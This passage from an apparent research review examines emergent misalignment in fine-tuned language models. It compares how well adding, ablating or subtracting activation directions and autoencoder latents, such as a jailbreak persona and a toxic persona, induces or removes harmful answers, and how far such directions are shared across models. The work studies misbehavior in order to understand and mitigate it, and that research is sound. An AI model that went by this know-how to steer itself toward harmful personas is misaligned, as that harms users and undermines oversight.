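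Adding a direction can cause misbehavior even when fine-tuning has made little or no use of that direction. One of the nine latents that worked in Gemma 3 is associated with arguments for lethal force, and adding it made 12.5% of answers misaligned. Among the latents that harmful fine-tuning amplified, Vetter and colleagues rank it 200th for legal advice and 4,063rd for medical advice. For security advice, the harmful data reduced its activation. All three fine-tuned models still misbehaved in at least a quarter of their answers. The latent that made 62% of answers misaligned ranked between 87th and 120th, and across the four models, how much a latent was amplified did not predict how well it steered.

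Adding a direction that is sufficient to cause misbehavior does not always produce the same mixture of misbehavior as fine-tuning. When Wang and colleagues tested for several kinds separately, they found that the toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it give more false answers. A latent for sarcasm and satire did cause false answers. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture, and no single latent reproduced any of them. Adding a direction can therefore match a fine-tuned model's total rate of misbehavior while producing a different set of behaviors.

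Drake and Eberstadt pushed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model toward the misalignment direction while training it on code, to see whether this would install broad misbehavior. It produced no more than a random push did. They conclude that broad misbehavior depends on how training changes the weights and is not just movement along one direction. The experiment supports this only weakly, because it was a single run and the failure has a simpler explanation. Supplying the direction during training reduces the pressure on the weights to produce it themselves.

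### What random directions add to the case

A defender of the one-direction account can reply that very few directions pass the test. Vetter and colleagues steered three of their models with 50 latents each, drawn at random from the same lists of the 200 most amplified latents. At each latent's best coherent strength, the average misalignment rate was 0.06% in both Gemma 2 and Llama and 0.20% in Qwen. With 240 answers per latent, 0.06% is about seven misaligned answers out of 12,000. The latents they had chosen by hand averaged 4.63% in Gemma 2, 2.22% in Llama and 3.28% in Qwen. They give no random baseline for Gemma 3, the model with the 62% result.

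This control is more demanding than an arbitrary vector would be, because harmful fine-tuning had amplified the random latents. As a similar control, Cao and colleagues added the average shift caused by fine-tuning on secure code to Qwen3.5-27B. This produced no harmful answers on either set of requests, and all but one of the 613 answers were coherent. The model fine-tuned on secure code did answer harmfully, at rates of 9.9% and 15.0%, so this kind of steering test can miss a real change in behavior.

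Wang and colleagues also found that steering the original GPT-4o toward the toxic persona latent made the answers in every dataset of wrong advice more probable and the answers in almost every dataset of correct advice less probable. This supports their proposed mechanism, in which training on bad advice strengthens the persona because a stronger persona reduces the training error. The result doesn't show how much of the misbehavior caused by that training depends on the direction.

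The random controls are evidence against the idea that any disturbance will make a model malicious. They are much less useful for determining whether one direction matters or several do, because a random latent is a weak comparison for the toxic persona latent. Other latents with harmful meanings are a better comparison, and when Vetter's team tried those, at least four produced misbehavior in every model.

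## How much misbehavior removing one direction takes away

Removing a direction from a model that fine-tuning has misaligned tests what the misbehavior depends on more directly than adding the direction to a well-behaved model. In the best-controlled removal experiment, a little over half of the misbehavior that fine-tuning had added disappeared. Other results imply reductions from 25% to about 95%. Most of the highest figures come from experiments that pushed the model the opposite way instead of only removing the direction.

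### Necessity and the share removed

A direction is necessary for a model's misbehavior if the model can't misbehave without it. In practice necessity is usually partial, so it helps to express it as a share:

share removed = (*r* − *a*) / (*r* − *b*)

Here *r* is the fine-tuned model's misalignment rate, *a* is its rate after the intervention, and *b* is the rate of a benign control model, ideally one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field. If an intervention reduces the rate from 20% to 8% and the benign rate is 2%, it has removed 12 of the 18 percentage points above the benign rate, or 67%. Ignoring the benign rate would give 60%.

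Ablation and negative steering can remove very different shares of the misbehavior, as the two-number toy model illustrates. Subtracting 5 units of the direction from the misaligned activation (5, 4) reduces its projection from 6.2 to 1.2, which matches an aligned answer. Subtracting 15 units reduces it to −8.8, far below any aligned answer. A real model steered that far might be so cautious or deferential that it would stop misbehaving whatever had caused the misbehavior. Ablation always sets the projection to zero, so the experimenter can't keep subtracting more until the misbehavior stops. Zero isn't perfectly neutral, though, because the aligned answers lie slightly above it.

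With negative steering, researchers usually try several strengths and report the lowest misalignment rate they reach while the text stays coherent. The share of misbehavior removed then measures how well steering against the direction works as a treatment, which may differ from how much of the misbehavior the direction causes. Steering can reduce misbehavior that the direction didn't cause, just as aspirin relieves headaches that a lack of aspirin didn't cause.

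### Ablating a model's own direction

Drake and Eberstadt ran their removal test on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The version fully fine-tuned on insecure code had almost no misbehavior to remove. They computed the direction from the medical model's own misaligned and aligned answers, ablated it while the model ran, and sampled 800 answers in each condition.

Without intervention, 21.4% of the answers were misaligned. Ablating the direction in the band of layers where this worked best reduced the rate to 9.8% and left coherence about the same. The model trained on good medical advice had a rate of 1.0%, so the ablation removed 11.6 of the 20.4 percentage points separating the two models, or 57%.

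When Drake and Eberstadt removed a random direction instead, the rate stayed near 22%. The details of such a control matter more for ablation than for steering. This model's activations have 5,120 dimensions, and an activation's projection onto a random direction is typically only about a seventieth of the activation's length. Ablating a random direction would therefore change almost nothing, and the model would probably behave as before. Drake and Eberstadt matched the control to the real ablation in size and coherence, which makes it a much better test of whether disturbance alone could explain the fall.

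The 57% figure is rough. With 800 answers per condition, sampling error alone gives a range of about 45% to 69%. The figure also comes from a single training run, and choosing the band of layers with the largest effect makes the direction's effect look somewhat larger than it is.

Ablating the direction at every layer reduced the rate further, to 3.1%, which would mean it removed 90% of the misalignment. But the answers also became less coherent, and Drake and Eberstadt divide by all answers, so answers that turn into gibberish lower the misalignment rate. If half of the answers had become incoherent, 3.1% of all answers would be 6.2% of the coherent ones. The 90% is therefore best treated as an upper limit.

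The 57% also overstates how much of the change the ablation reversed, at least in the threshold model, where fine-tuning shifts all of a model's answers toward a fixed cutoff. With a benign rate of 1.0%, a misalignment rate of 21.4% corresponds to a shift of 1.53 standard deviations, and a rate of 9.8% to a shift of 1.03. The ablation therefore removed over half of the excess misaligned answers but only about a third of the shift. That share is not very sensitive to the benign rate, since it would be 28% with a benign rate of 0.5% and 40% with a rate of 2%. Even the all-layer ablation, if its measured effect is accurate, would have removed only 70% of the shift.

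The difference between the two measures also matters when several directions contribute to the shift. In the earlier example of five equal contributions, ablating one direction would reduce the misalignment rate from about 20% to 13%. The share removed would be roughly 37%, although the direction contributed only a fifth of the shift. The five shares would add up to about 185%, so they can't be treated as parts of a total, even when the intervention is a clean ablation.

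Li and colleagues report a larger effect in a model that misbehaved much less. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct had a misalignment rate of 4.48%. Ablating its own direction at a single layer reduced the rate to 1.30%, while ablating a direction from a model trained on insecure code raised it. Without a benign control, the exact share removed is unknown. It is at least 71%, which assumes a benign model would never misbehave, and would be 91% if a benign model misbehaved 1% of the time.

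The corresponding fall in the underlying shift is even less certain. It would be 84% if the benign rate were 1%, but only 38% if it were 0.1%. When the starting rate is this low, whether the direction accounts for most of the change or a minority of it depends on a difference in the benign rate that few experiments could detect. Li and colleagues also report no random-direction control for this test. The result is reasonable evidence that the direction matters in a second family of models, but it doesn't reliably measure how much.

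### Subtracting a direction in small and synthetic models

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* subtracts a direction in a way that largely avoids overshooting. In each of its four small models, the direction is the fine-tuned model's average activation minus the original model's on the same 115 prompts. The paper tests subtracting a quarter, half and all of this difference. Subtracting all of it brings the fine-tuned model's average back to the original's, but not past it.

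At the best strength, the number of answers containing stray code fell from 70 to 32 in Qwen, from 83 to 32 in Llama, from 49 to 28 in Gemma and from 55 to 17 in Ministral. The original models each gave 4 such answers, so the excess over the originals fell by 47% to 75%. In the threshold model, the shift fell by 31% to 56%.

Random directions of the same size had much less effect in three of the models. In Gemma, one of four random directions failed the control test because it achieved at least half of the real direction's reduction. Two runs of the unmodified Llama model gave 83 and 72 answers with stray code, so differences of around ten answers can arise without any intervention.

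The same strengths also reduced misbehavior on 12 new prompts about topics such as deception and manipulation, which were not used to compute the direction or choose the strength. Across the four models, the number of misbehaving answers fell from 24 of 48 to 5. The original models gave no such answers, so the share removed was 79%. The main result is therefore unlikely to depend on having picked the best of three strengths.

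However, this measure counts stray code rather than malicious answers. That limitation matters more because the subtraction directly affects little more than the first token of the answer. Its success suggests that the first token often determines whether the model writes code or prose, but there is little reason to expect one token to have the same influence over whether an answer is malicious.

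The benign baseline is also too low for this measure. It comes from the original models, but fine-tuning on secure code can make a model answer ordinary questions with code too. One secure-code model that Drake and Eberstadt tested did so 17% of the time. At that rate, a benign model would give about 20 stray-code answers out of 115, and Qwen's share would rise from 58% to 76%, but some of the stray code would then have nothing to do with insecurity or misalignment.

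Subtraction was far less effective in the artificial setting that Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They trained small models from scratch on invented token sequences. Each task has two valid answers, such as the first or last item in a sequence, and the researchers arbitrarily labeled one misaligned. They trained the models to give the aligned answers, then briefly trained them to give the misaligned answer to one task in one domain. The models began giving misaligned answers to other tasks too.

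Askin and colleagues compared the activations of the aligned and misaligned models at one layer and took the single direction that best captured the differences. They measured changes along this direction in units of the models' average difference along it. In the first of their two artificial worlds, adding five units to the aligned model reduced its aligned answers from 96% to 23%, but subtracting three units from the misaligned model reduced its misaligned answers only from 42% to 32%. The aligned model gave at most 4% misaligned answers, so the subtraction removed about a quarter of the difference between the two models' rates. In the second world, subtracting five units reduced misaligned answers from 58% to 49%. The aligned model's rate there was 22%, so the subtraction again removed a quarter of the difference.

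They describe an asymmetry in which pushing is easy and reversing is hard. They suggest this is because fine-tuning moves the weights into a stable state that fits the new answers better, and shifting the activations along one direction only partly undoes this. A simpler reason may also contribute in the first world. The direction came from the one combination of task and domain used for the misalignment training, so it could fit the others poorly, and the 42% is an average over all 30 combinations.

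Causing a behavior by adding a direction isn't always easier than removing it by subtracting the direction. In the small models fine-tuned on insecure code, subtracting the direction removed much of the stray code, while adding it to the original models produced little or none. Which is easier seems to depend on the kind of behavior and on where the researchers intervene.

### Subtracting autoencoder latents

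Vetter and colleagues report the highest shares, from subtracting individual autoencoder latents from models fine-tuned on harmful advice. In Gemma 2, subtracting the latent that had made a well-behaved model demand worship lowered the misalignment rate to close to 1% for all three training datasets. In Gemma 3, subtracting the jailbreak persona latent, which had produced misalignment in 62% of answers, removed 85% of the excess misalignment from the model trained on medical advice but only 36% from the one trained on legal advice.

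The table gives the share of misbehavior removed for each result with usable figures. The rows for insecure code count answers with stray code, out of 115.

| Model and harmful training data | Intervention | Before → after | Benign model | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical | Ablation, best band of layers | 21.4% → 9.8% | 1.0% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical | Ablation, all layers, less coherent | 21.4% → 3.1% | 1.0% | 90% |
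| Olmo-3.1-32B, medical | Ablation, one layer | 4.48% → 1.30% | Not reported | 71% or more |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, insecure code | Subtraction | 70 → 32 | 4 | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, insecure code | Subtraction | 83 → 32 | 4 | 65% |
| Gemma-2-2B, insecure code | Subtraction | 49 → 28 | 4 | 47% |
| Ministral-3-3B, insecure code | Subtraction | 55 → 17 | 4 | 75% |
| Synthetic world 1 | Subtraction | 42% → 32% | 4% or less | 24–26% |
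| Synthetic world 2 | Subtraction | 58% → 49% | 22% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 27B, medical | Subtraction, jailbreak persona latent | 35.0% → 5.4% | 0% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B, legal | Subtraction, jailbreak persona latent | 25.4% → 16.3% | 0% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 27B, security | Subtraction, jailbreak persona latent | 27.1% → 6.3% | 0% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B, all three datasets | Subtraction, worship latent | 16.7–27.5% → about 1% | 0–0.4% | About 95% |

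Wang and colleagues also report that all ten of their selected latents can suppress misalignment in several fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o. They plot the reductions but don't give the exact rates needed to compute the share of misalignment removed.

Results from the same experiments make it hard to conclude from a 95% share that one direction is responsible for nearly all the misbehavior. Vetter and colleagues separately subtracted each of nine latents from the Gemma 3 model trained on medical advice. Three of them each removed more than three-quarters of the misbehavior, and the nine shares add up to 482%. The latents may overlap, and the threshold effect inflates each share, but overshooting probably contributes too. The weakest subtraction tested in Gemma 3 had a strength of 3,500, two-thirds of the strength that produced the 62% result.

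Vetter and colleagues also suppressed misalignment by turning up latents associated with safety and ordinary assistant behavior, which harmful fine-tuning had weakened. A latent for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced the misalignment rate in Gemma 2's medical model from 27.5% to 1.25%, a share of 95%. A latent for statements about being an assistant reduced Llama's rate from 22.9% to 1.7%, a share of 94%. If making a model more polite and uncertain reduces misalignment as much as subtracting a megalomaniac persona does, a large reduction can't show that the misbehavior came from the direction used to suppress it.

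In defense of the one-direction account, the choice of direction still seems to matter a great deal. Subtracting a latent associated with infidelity removed only 17% of the misbehavior from Gemma 3's medical model, and the rate in the legal model rose. The successful interventions also didn't make the models less incoherent, so they weren't simply improving the answers in general. This is good evidence that the effective latents have something to do with misalignment. But Vetter and colleagues tested random latents only for producing misalignment, not for suppressing it, so it is unclear how unusual it would be to remove 17% or even 50% of the misbehavior.

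How much misalignment a latent produces in a steering test also doesn't predict how well it suppresses misalignment. In Gemma 2 and Qwen, the latents that produced the most misalignment didn't suppress it consistently across the three datasets. In Gemma 3, a latent outside the six that produced the most misalignment removed 88%, 66% and 74% of it from the medical, legal and security models, more overall than the jailbreak persona did. Vetter and colleagues suggest that suppression works best when a latent produces misalignment through the same mechanism as the fine-tuning.

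The coherence limit may explain some of the failures. Gemma 3's legal model was already incoherent in 7.1% of its answers before steering, which left little room below the 10% limit. Subtracting the jailbreak persona more strongly might have removed more than 36%, but the limit prevented this. The shares in the table therefore partly depend on how much steering was possible before each model became too incoherent.

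### Why some misbehavior remains

After ablation in the best band of layers, Drake and Eberstadt's medical model still misbehaved almost ten times as often as the model trained on good advice. They may have estimated the direction badly or removed it from too few layers, or much of the misbehavior may depend on other directions. Only the last of these explanations counts against a single dominant direction.

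If one true direction carries the whole shift, the effect of removing a badly estimated direction depends on *c*, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction. The true direction has a component of length *c* along the estimate, and removing that component reduces the shift along the true direction by a fraction *c*². The estimate would have to be very far off to remove only a third of the shift, since *c* would have to be about 0.57, which is an angle of 55 degrees.

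Random noise can't produce an error that large here. Drake and Eberstadt repeatedly split the answers in half and computed the direction from each half. The two versions agreed closely, with a reliability of about 0.98 after correction for the smaller samples. Noise at that level would leave only about 2% of the shift in place, not two-thirds.

A systematic error is harder to rule out, because a difference of averages can also pick up differences in topic and style. More answers would only estimate the same wrong vector more precisely, and splitting the sample would not reveal the error. An error of 55 degrees would still be surprising for a direction whose removal more than halves the misalignment rate, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

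Extending the ablation from the chosen band to every layer reduced the remaining shift from about 67% of the original to 30%. This gives some support to the idea that the narrower ablation covered too few layers, since layers outside the band can restore the direction or use it themselves. However, the lower rate may be mainly due to gibberish. Ablating a random direction at every layer, with equal damage to coherence, would help settle this. In Olmo, removing a direction at just one layer was enough to eliminate most of the excess misbehavior, although that model had little to begin with.

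The strongest sign that other directions are involved comes from the weights. Drake and Eberstadt split the weight change from medical fine-tuning into components and restored only the largest ones. Misalignment rose steadily as they restored more components and leveled off near the full rate, so it doesn't come from one simple change to the weights. The same procedure with good medical advice produced almost no misalignment.

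This is weaker evidence about activations, because many separate changes to the weights could all strengthen the same activation direction. Researchers would learn more by repeating the experiment with the misalignment direction ablated throughout, to see whether the additional components still increased misbehavior.

Different latents in GPT-4o produced different kinds of misbehavior, so the kinds that remain after removing a direction could also help explain why some misbehavior persists. If the removal eliminated one kind and left another nearly unchanged, incomplete removal of a single cause would be a poor explanation. A total misalignment rate such as 9.8% doesn't show which kinds remain.

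The available data make random estimation error a very unlikely explanation and suggest that the number of layers matters, but they can't distinguish a systematically wrong direction from several real ones. Removing a second direction would reduce misbehavior in either case, so it wouldn't distinguish them either. A better test would be to search for the single vector whose ablation removes the most misbehavior without reducing coherence, then ablate it on new questions. If most of the shift remained, a badly chosen direction could no longer explain the result.

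## Whether different misaligned models share the same direction

A direction taken from one misaligned model can account for misbehavior in general only if other misaligned models depend on it too. By the usual measure, models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice have similar directions, but these mostly aren't similar to the directions in models fine-tuned on code. By a stricter measure, even the directions for different kinds of bad advice overlap little.

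### Cosine similarity and shared variance

Researchers usually compare two directions by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. The calculation is like a projection, but with both directions scaled to length one. It gives 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The toy model's misalignment direction, (0.6, 0.8), has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with (1, 0).

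Squaring the cosine between two directions gives their shared variance, the fraction of one direction's squared length that lies along the other. Cosines of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 correspond to 64%, 9% and 1% shared variance, so the overlap is smaller than the cosine suggests.

Ablating another model's direction removes a fraction of a model's shift equal to the squared cosine between that direction and the model's own, just as ablating a badly estimated direction does. In the threshold model with a benign rate of 1%, this would lower a misalignment rate of 20% to about 4% at a cosine of 0.8, to 16% at 0.3, and to just under 20% at 0.1.

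A very small overlap between two directions can still be statistically significant. According to *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the cosines between random directions in spaces of 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.016 to 0.020. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore far above chance, although it means only 1% shared variance.

### Whitening

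Raw cosines can exaggerate similarity because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) shows that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine between any two tokens. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), randomly chosen vectors from the early language model GPT-2 had an average cosine of 0.997, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

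Whitening corrects for this by rescaling the space so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, as *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) defines it. For example, the directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a raw cosine of 0.98 because they share a large first coordinate. If ordinary activations have a standard deviation of 10 in that coordinate and 1 in the second, whitening turns the directions into (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0.

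For directions *a* and *b* and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how activations vary together, the whitened cosine is

cos_w(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀΣ⁻¹*b* / √((*a*ᵀΣ⁻¹*a*)(*b*ᵀΣ⁻¹*b*))

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) estimates Σ from 600 activations and adds a small constant to its diagonal. A correction like this is needed because 600 samples are too few to determine how activations vary in every dimension. The whitened cosine between the two directions being compared also depends on the layer. In the paper's 3-billion-parameter model, it ranged from 0.47 in the first layer to −0.23 in a late one.

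A misalignment direction is the difference between two average activations, so any offset that all activations share cancels out. This removes much of the problem behind GPT-2's extreme figure, which therefore doesn't apply directly to misalignment directions. But coordinates with a large variance can still dominate the difference.

### Agreement between advice-trained models

The best-known evidence for a shared direction is the convergence result from Soligo's team. Li and colleagues restate it as cosines mostly above 0.8, or at least 64% shared variance, between the directions of models fine-tuned on different datasets. Their own measurements in Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct partly confirm it, with an average cosine of 0.77 between the medical and financial directions and a minimum of 0.73 across layers.

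In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Li and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.80 between the medical direction and one from a model fine-tuned on unpopular aesthetic preferences. In one training example, the assistant says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. Dangerous medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences have no subject in common, so the result is evidence for a general direction. That direction may also represent something milder than malice, such as a tendency to give answers that most people would reject.

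Nadaf reports even closer agreement between the published medical, financial and sports versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He compared how fine-tuning had shifted their activations and found a sharing index of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random weight changes. The index was between 0.84 and 0.94 in all 24 layers he measured. Fine-tuning on financial advice also raised the model's preference for misaligned answers to medical questions by 51 nats (a unit of log-probability), and medical fine-tuning raised the preference on financial questions by 11 nats.

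Random weight changes are a weak control, because any real fine-tuning may shift activations in a common way. Drake and Eberstadt found a large common shift in their instruction-tuned Qwen models. Fine-tuning on either insecure or secure code moved activations back toward the base model, with cosines of 0.75 to 0.80 between the shift and the direction toward the base model. Two such shifts would have a cosine of about 0.6 with each other even if they were otherwise unrelated and only one of the models misbehaved. Nadaf subtracted a common component before comparing his models, but models fine-tuned on good advice would have been a stricter control.

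Arturi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior*, also found that different harmful datasets produced similar weight updates, with high cosines between them. Models whose weights lay partway between those of two misaligned models were still harmful. They conclude that different datasets lead to the same set of parameter directions, which is a weaker claim than that they lead to a single direction.

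An experiment by Nadaf suggests a limit to this convergence. He added together the weight updates from four harmful datasets, without further training. Three of the four updates each raised the probability of misaligned answers more than the sum did. If all four had pushed the model the same way, the sum should have had at least as strong an effect as any one of them. Nadaf attributes the weaker effect to interference between updates that change the same parameters, so the result is not clear evidence that the updates are unrelated.

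### Advice and code

The agreement largely disappears if one of the models was fine-tuned on code. Li and colleagues compared datasets that differed in subject, format or both. The table shows the average cosines across layers.

| Directions compared | Model | Same subject | Same format | Cosine | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, aesthetic preferences | Qwen2.5-32B | No | Yes | 0.80 | 64% |
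| Medical advice, financial advice | Olmo-3.1-32B | No | Yes | 0.77 | 59% |
| Medical advice, the same advice as code | Qwen2.5-32B | Yes | No | 0.46 | 21% |
| Financial advice, insecure code | Olmo-3.1-32B | No | No | 0.18 | 3% |
| Medical advice, insecure code | Olmo-3.1-32B | No | No | −0.04 | 0.2% |
| Medical advice, aesthetic preferences as code | Qwen2.5-32B | No | No | −0.12 | 1% |

Rewriting the medical advice as code made the directions differ much more than keeping the conversational format and changing the topic to musical taste. Askin and colleagues found a similar pattern in behavior. They fine-tuned models on one combination of task and topic and tested them on others. Misalignment spread easily to new topics when the task stayed the same, but far less when the task changed, even if the topics were similar.

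These results are strong evidence against the claim that every misaligned model has nearly the same direction. The original convergence result seems to reflect the similarity of the datasets used. But the low cosine similarities between the code-trained and advice-trained models' directions don't prove that the code-trained models lack the advice-trained models' direction, because the difference of averages may also pick up their habit of answering in code. Training data do seem to have this kind of effect, since *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports moderate to high overlap between a model's activation shifts on its training prompts and those on its test prompts.

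The shared part could also be present without being the largest. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* compared the three main components of the activation differences for insecure code with those for a dataset of toxic text. The second component for code closely matched the first component for toxic text, so comparing only the first component of each would have missed this.

Nadaf's measurements on an unmodified model also suggest that code isn't a special case before fine-tuning. For each of four domains, including code, he compared activations under "reckless" and "cautious" descriptions of the speaker and kept the four main directions of difference. Across the six pairs of domains, the sets of directions shared 48% to 55% of their variance, with an average of 51%, compared with less than 0.1% for random sets.

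Some of this agreement comes from the method, which used the same contrast between recklessness and caution in every domain. A contrast in writing style gave even more agreement across domains, 80%. Nadaf answers that 82% of the shared persona structure lies outside the shared style structure, which is good evidence that the two are different. However, even if a model represents recklessness similarly in medicine and code, fine-tuning on insecure code may not use that representation.

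*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* rejects a single "evilness" vector, based on results from models that learned acceptable behavior in one context and repeated it where it was harmful. For example, models fine-tuned to select farm animals by sex went on to discriminate between men and women. The misalignment directions for gender equality, privacy and physical safety were nearly perpendicular. However, each model misbehaved mainly in its own area, and none exceeded 2% on the usual emergent misalignment questions. The result therefore shows that not all harmful answers share a direction, but it doesn't test whether broadly misaligned models do.

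### Overlap after whitening

Drake and Eberstadt's whitened figures are the strongest challenge to the convergence result because they are low even between different kinds of advice. The comparison covers four harmful datasets and versions of Qwen2.5-32B.

| Training data | Whitened cosine | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, repeated training runs | 0.75–0.84 | 56–71% |
| Insecure code and medical advice | 0.27 | 7% |
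| Medical and financial advice | 0.12 | 1.4% |
| Insecure code and sports advice | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| Medical and sports advice | 0.10 | 1.0% |
| Financial and sports advice | 0.04 | 0.2% |
| Insecure code and financial advice | 0.03 | 0.1% |

In all six pairs of datasets, the two directions overlapped more than directions unrelated to misalignment did, so they have something in common. But based on the repeated runs, the highest agreement to expect is about 0.8, and even the closest pair is far below that. When Drake and Eberstadt re-estimated the code direction from four separate runs, its cosine with the medical direction varied from 0.18 to 0.30. They trust the large gap between repeated runs and different datasets, but not the order of the weaker pairs.

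Whitening accounts for much of the difference from the earlier results. The directions for financial and sports advice had a raw cosine of 0.57, or 32% shared variance, which fell to 0.04 after whitening. Drake and Eberstadt also compared directions from the base and instruction-tuned versions of the model, and whitening reduced their cosine from 0.80 to 0.31 and their shared variance from 64% to about 10%.

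The whitened figures don't follow the pattern that Li and colleagues found with raw cosines. Code and medical advice are the closest pair, while two kinds of advice can be almost unrelated. The teams used different models, fine-tuning methods and measures, so whitening may not be the only cause of the reversal. Whatever the cause, the contrast between advice and code is less certain than it appears from the raw cosines alone.

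### Which cosine to use

Raw cosine is the right measure for predicting the effect of an ablation, because ablation removes a direction from the activations without rescaling them. If the financial and sports directions have a raw cosine of 0.57, ablating one removes 32% of a shift along the other, whatever their whitened cosine is.

Whitened cosine is better for judging whether the agreement is specific to misalignment. Two differences in writing style could have a high raw cosine because both involve coordinates that vary strongly in all text. The fall from 0.57 to 0.04 suggests that most of the agreement between the financial and sports directions is in such coordinates.

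The agreement could still matter, because later layers may use exactly those coordinates to produce harmful answers. Whitening gives more weight to a direction's unusual parts, which don't necessarily have more influence on behavior. Those parts can also be harder to estimate, but noise can't explain Drake and Eberstadt's low figures, because repeated runs on the same data still agreed well after whitening.

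A theoretical argument favors one kind of whitening. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) defines a "causal inner product", which rescales the space according to how the vectors for the model's possible output tokens vary. After this rescaling, concepts that can change independently tend to be perpendicular. Drake and Eberstadt also call their whitened measure causal, but it may not track effects on behavior despite the name.

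*Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested whether the theory helps map representations from one language to another. Across 17 models, using the theory's directions brought no measurable improvement over a matched control. The test did not involve misbehavior, but its result is a reason not to treat whitened cosine as the true measure and raw cosine as misleading.

### Removing another model's direction

If two models depend on the same direction, ablating one model's direction from the other should reduce the other's misbehavior. Soligo's team reported that this worked across many models. Drake and Eberstadt reported that ablating the insecure-code direction from their medical model did not reduce its misalignment, though ablating the model's own direction had roughly halved its misalignment rate.

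This failure rules out a large overlap but not a small one. At 7% shared variance, the threshold model predicts that the rate would fall only from 21% to about 18%, a drop that is hard to detect with 800 answers per condition. This prediction is rough because the 7% is a whitened figure.

Li and colleagues found that the same kind of ablation can make misbehavior worse. When they ablated the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model fine-tuned on medical advice, its misalignment rate rose from 4.48% to 15.28%. In the threshold model, this is a further shift of 0.67 standard deviations toward misbehavior, whatever the benign rate. If the benign rate is 1%, the ablation shifted the model about as far as the original fine-tuning did.

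The two directions are almost perpendicular in Olmo, so ablating the code direction should leave the medical model's misalignment direction nearly unchanged. The rise must have another cause. Ablation also removes any projection onto the code direction that existed before harmful fine-tuning. If that projection is large, removing it changes the activations substantially and may have disrupted something that kept the model well behaved. Ablating a random direction that changes the activations by the same amount would help test this. The result is strong evidence that ablating the code direction does not reduce misalignment in general, but weaker evidence about why.

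### Mapping directions between model families

Researchers can't directly compare directions from independently built models, because the same coordinate means different things in each. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* tries to solve this by fitting a linear map that uses one model's activations to predict a second model's activations on the same 115 prompts. Applying the map to the first model's misalignment direction gives a candidate direction for the second.

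Of the 12 possible transfers of a direction between the paper's four small models, six substantially reduced the number of answers containing stray code, by 13 to 46 out of 115. The direction mapped from Gemma reduced Qwen's count from 70 to 27, while Qwen's own direction reduced it to 32. These reductions need to be compared with controls before they can count as good evidence that model families share a direction.

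But all six transfers failed the control tests, because random or perpendicular directions of the same length worked about as well. The paper suggests the receiving models are sensitive to disturbance in general. The mapped directions may also have been unusually long, since random directions as long as a model's own direction had little effect in three of the four models.

The maps were also unreliable. The direction mapped from Gemma to Ministral separated misaligned from aligned activations with 90% accuracy, but the one mapped from Qwen to Gemma reached only 23%, worse than guessing. There were far fewer prompts than dimensions, so many different maps fit the data, and most of them need not preserve what matters for behavior. The experiment therefore leaves open whether independently built models share a misalignment direction, but it removes what would otherwise be the most impressive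 evidence that they do.

### Three clusters in one model family

In a 2025 draft posted on the forum LessWrong, Hunter compared directions from six misaligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Three were published models, one each fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports advice, and a fourth was another researcher's replication of the medical model. Hunter trained the other two, one on helpful answers full of profanity and one on malicious answers.

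The directions formed three clusters. The two medical directions had a cosine of 0.85 despite coming from different researchers. The cosine was 0.75 between the financial and sports directions and 0.41 between the profanity and malicious directions. Between clusters, the cosines were near zero or negative, as low as −0.24 between medical advice and profanity. Hunter puts the shared variance between the medical cluster and the profanity and malicious cluster at 5.6%.

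The separation of medical from financial advice is surprising, because both datasets consist of advice and Li and colleagues found a cosine of 0.77 between the two directions in Olmo. If Hunter's figures are right, a shared format isn't enough to produce a shared direction in every model. Differences in method may also contribute, because Hunter took each direction from the layer where it worked best, and these layers varied slightly.

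The draft contradicts itself about what the clusters mean. Its introduction describes a dominant shared component that explains 60–80% of the similarity structure, but its results section concludes that there are several independent mechanisms and no shared core. Readers are most likely to infer a dominant axis from the first principal component, the single line along which the six directions differ most, because it explains 48.5% of their variance.

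A large first component doesn't mean that the directions have much in common. For two exactly opposite directions, the first component would explain 100% of the variance. In Hunter's data, the medical directions are at one end of the component, the profanity and malicious directions are at the other, and the financial and sports directions are near the middle. The component separates kinds of misalignment, so it supports the draft's later conclusion. Even "independent" isn't quite accurate, because two directions with a cosine of −0.24 are slightly opposed, and that value is about 15 standard deviations from zero in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

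The steering results seem to point the other way. By Hunter's measure, the profanity and malicious directions were 57–64% effective on the published advice models, while the advice directions were only 12–15% effective on Hunter's models. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so geometric overlap alone can't explain this difference.

A simpler explanation is that steering toward profanity adds a new kind of misbehavior. A model that already gives bad medical advice can also become abusive, and a judge would score its answers as more misaligned even if the two tendencies were unrelated. The higher transfer rate therefore isn't good evidence of a shared direction. The draft also relies on one training run per model, so its exact angles and percentages are tentative.

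### Different directions with the same effect

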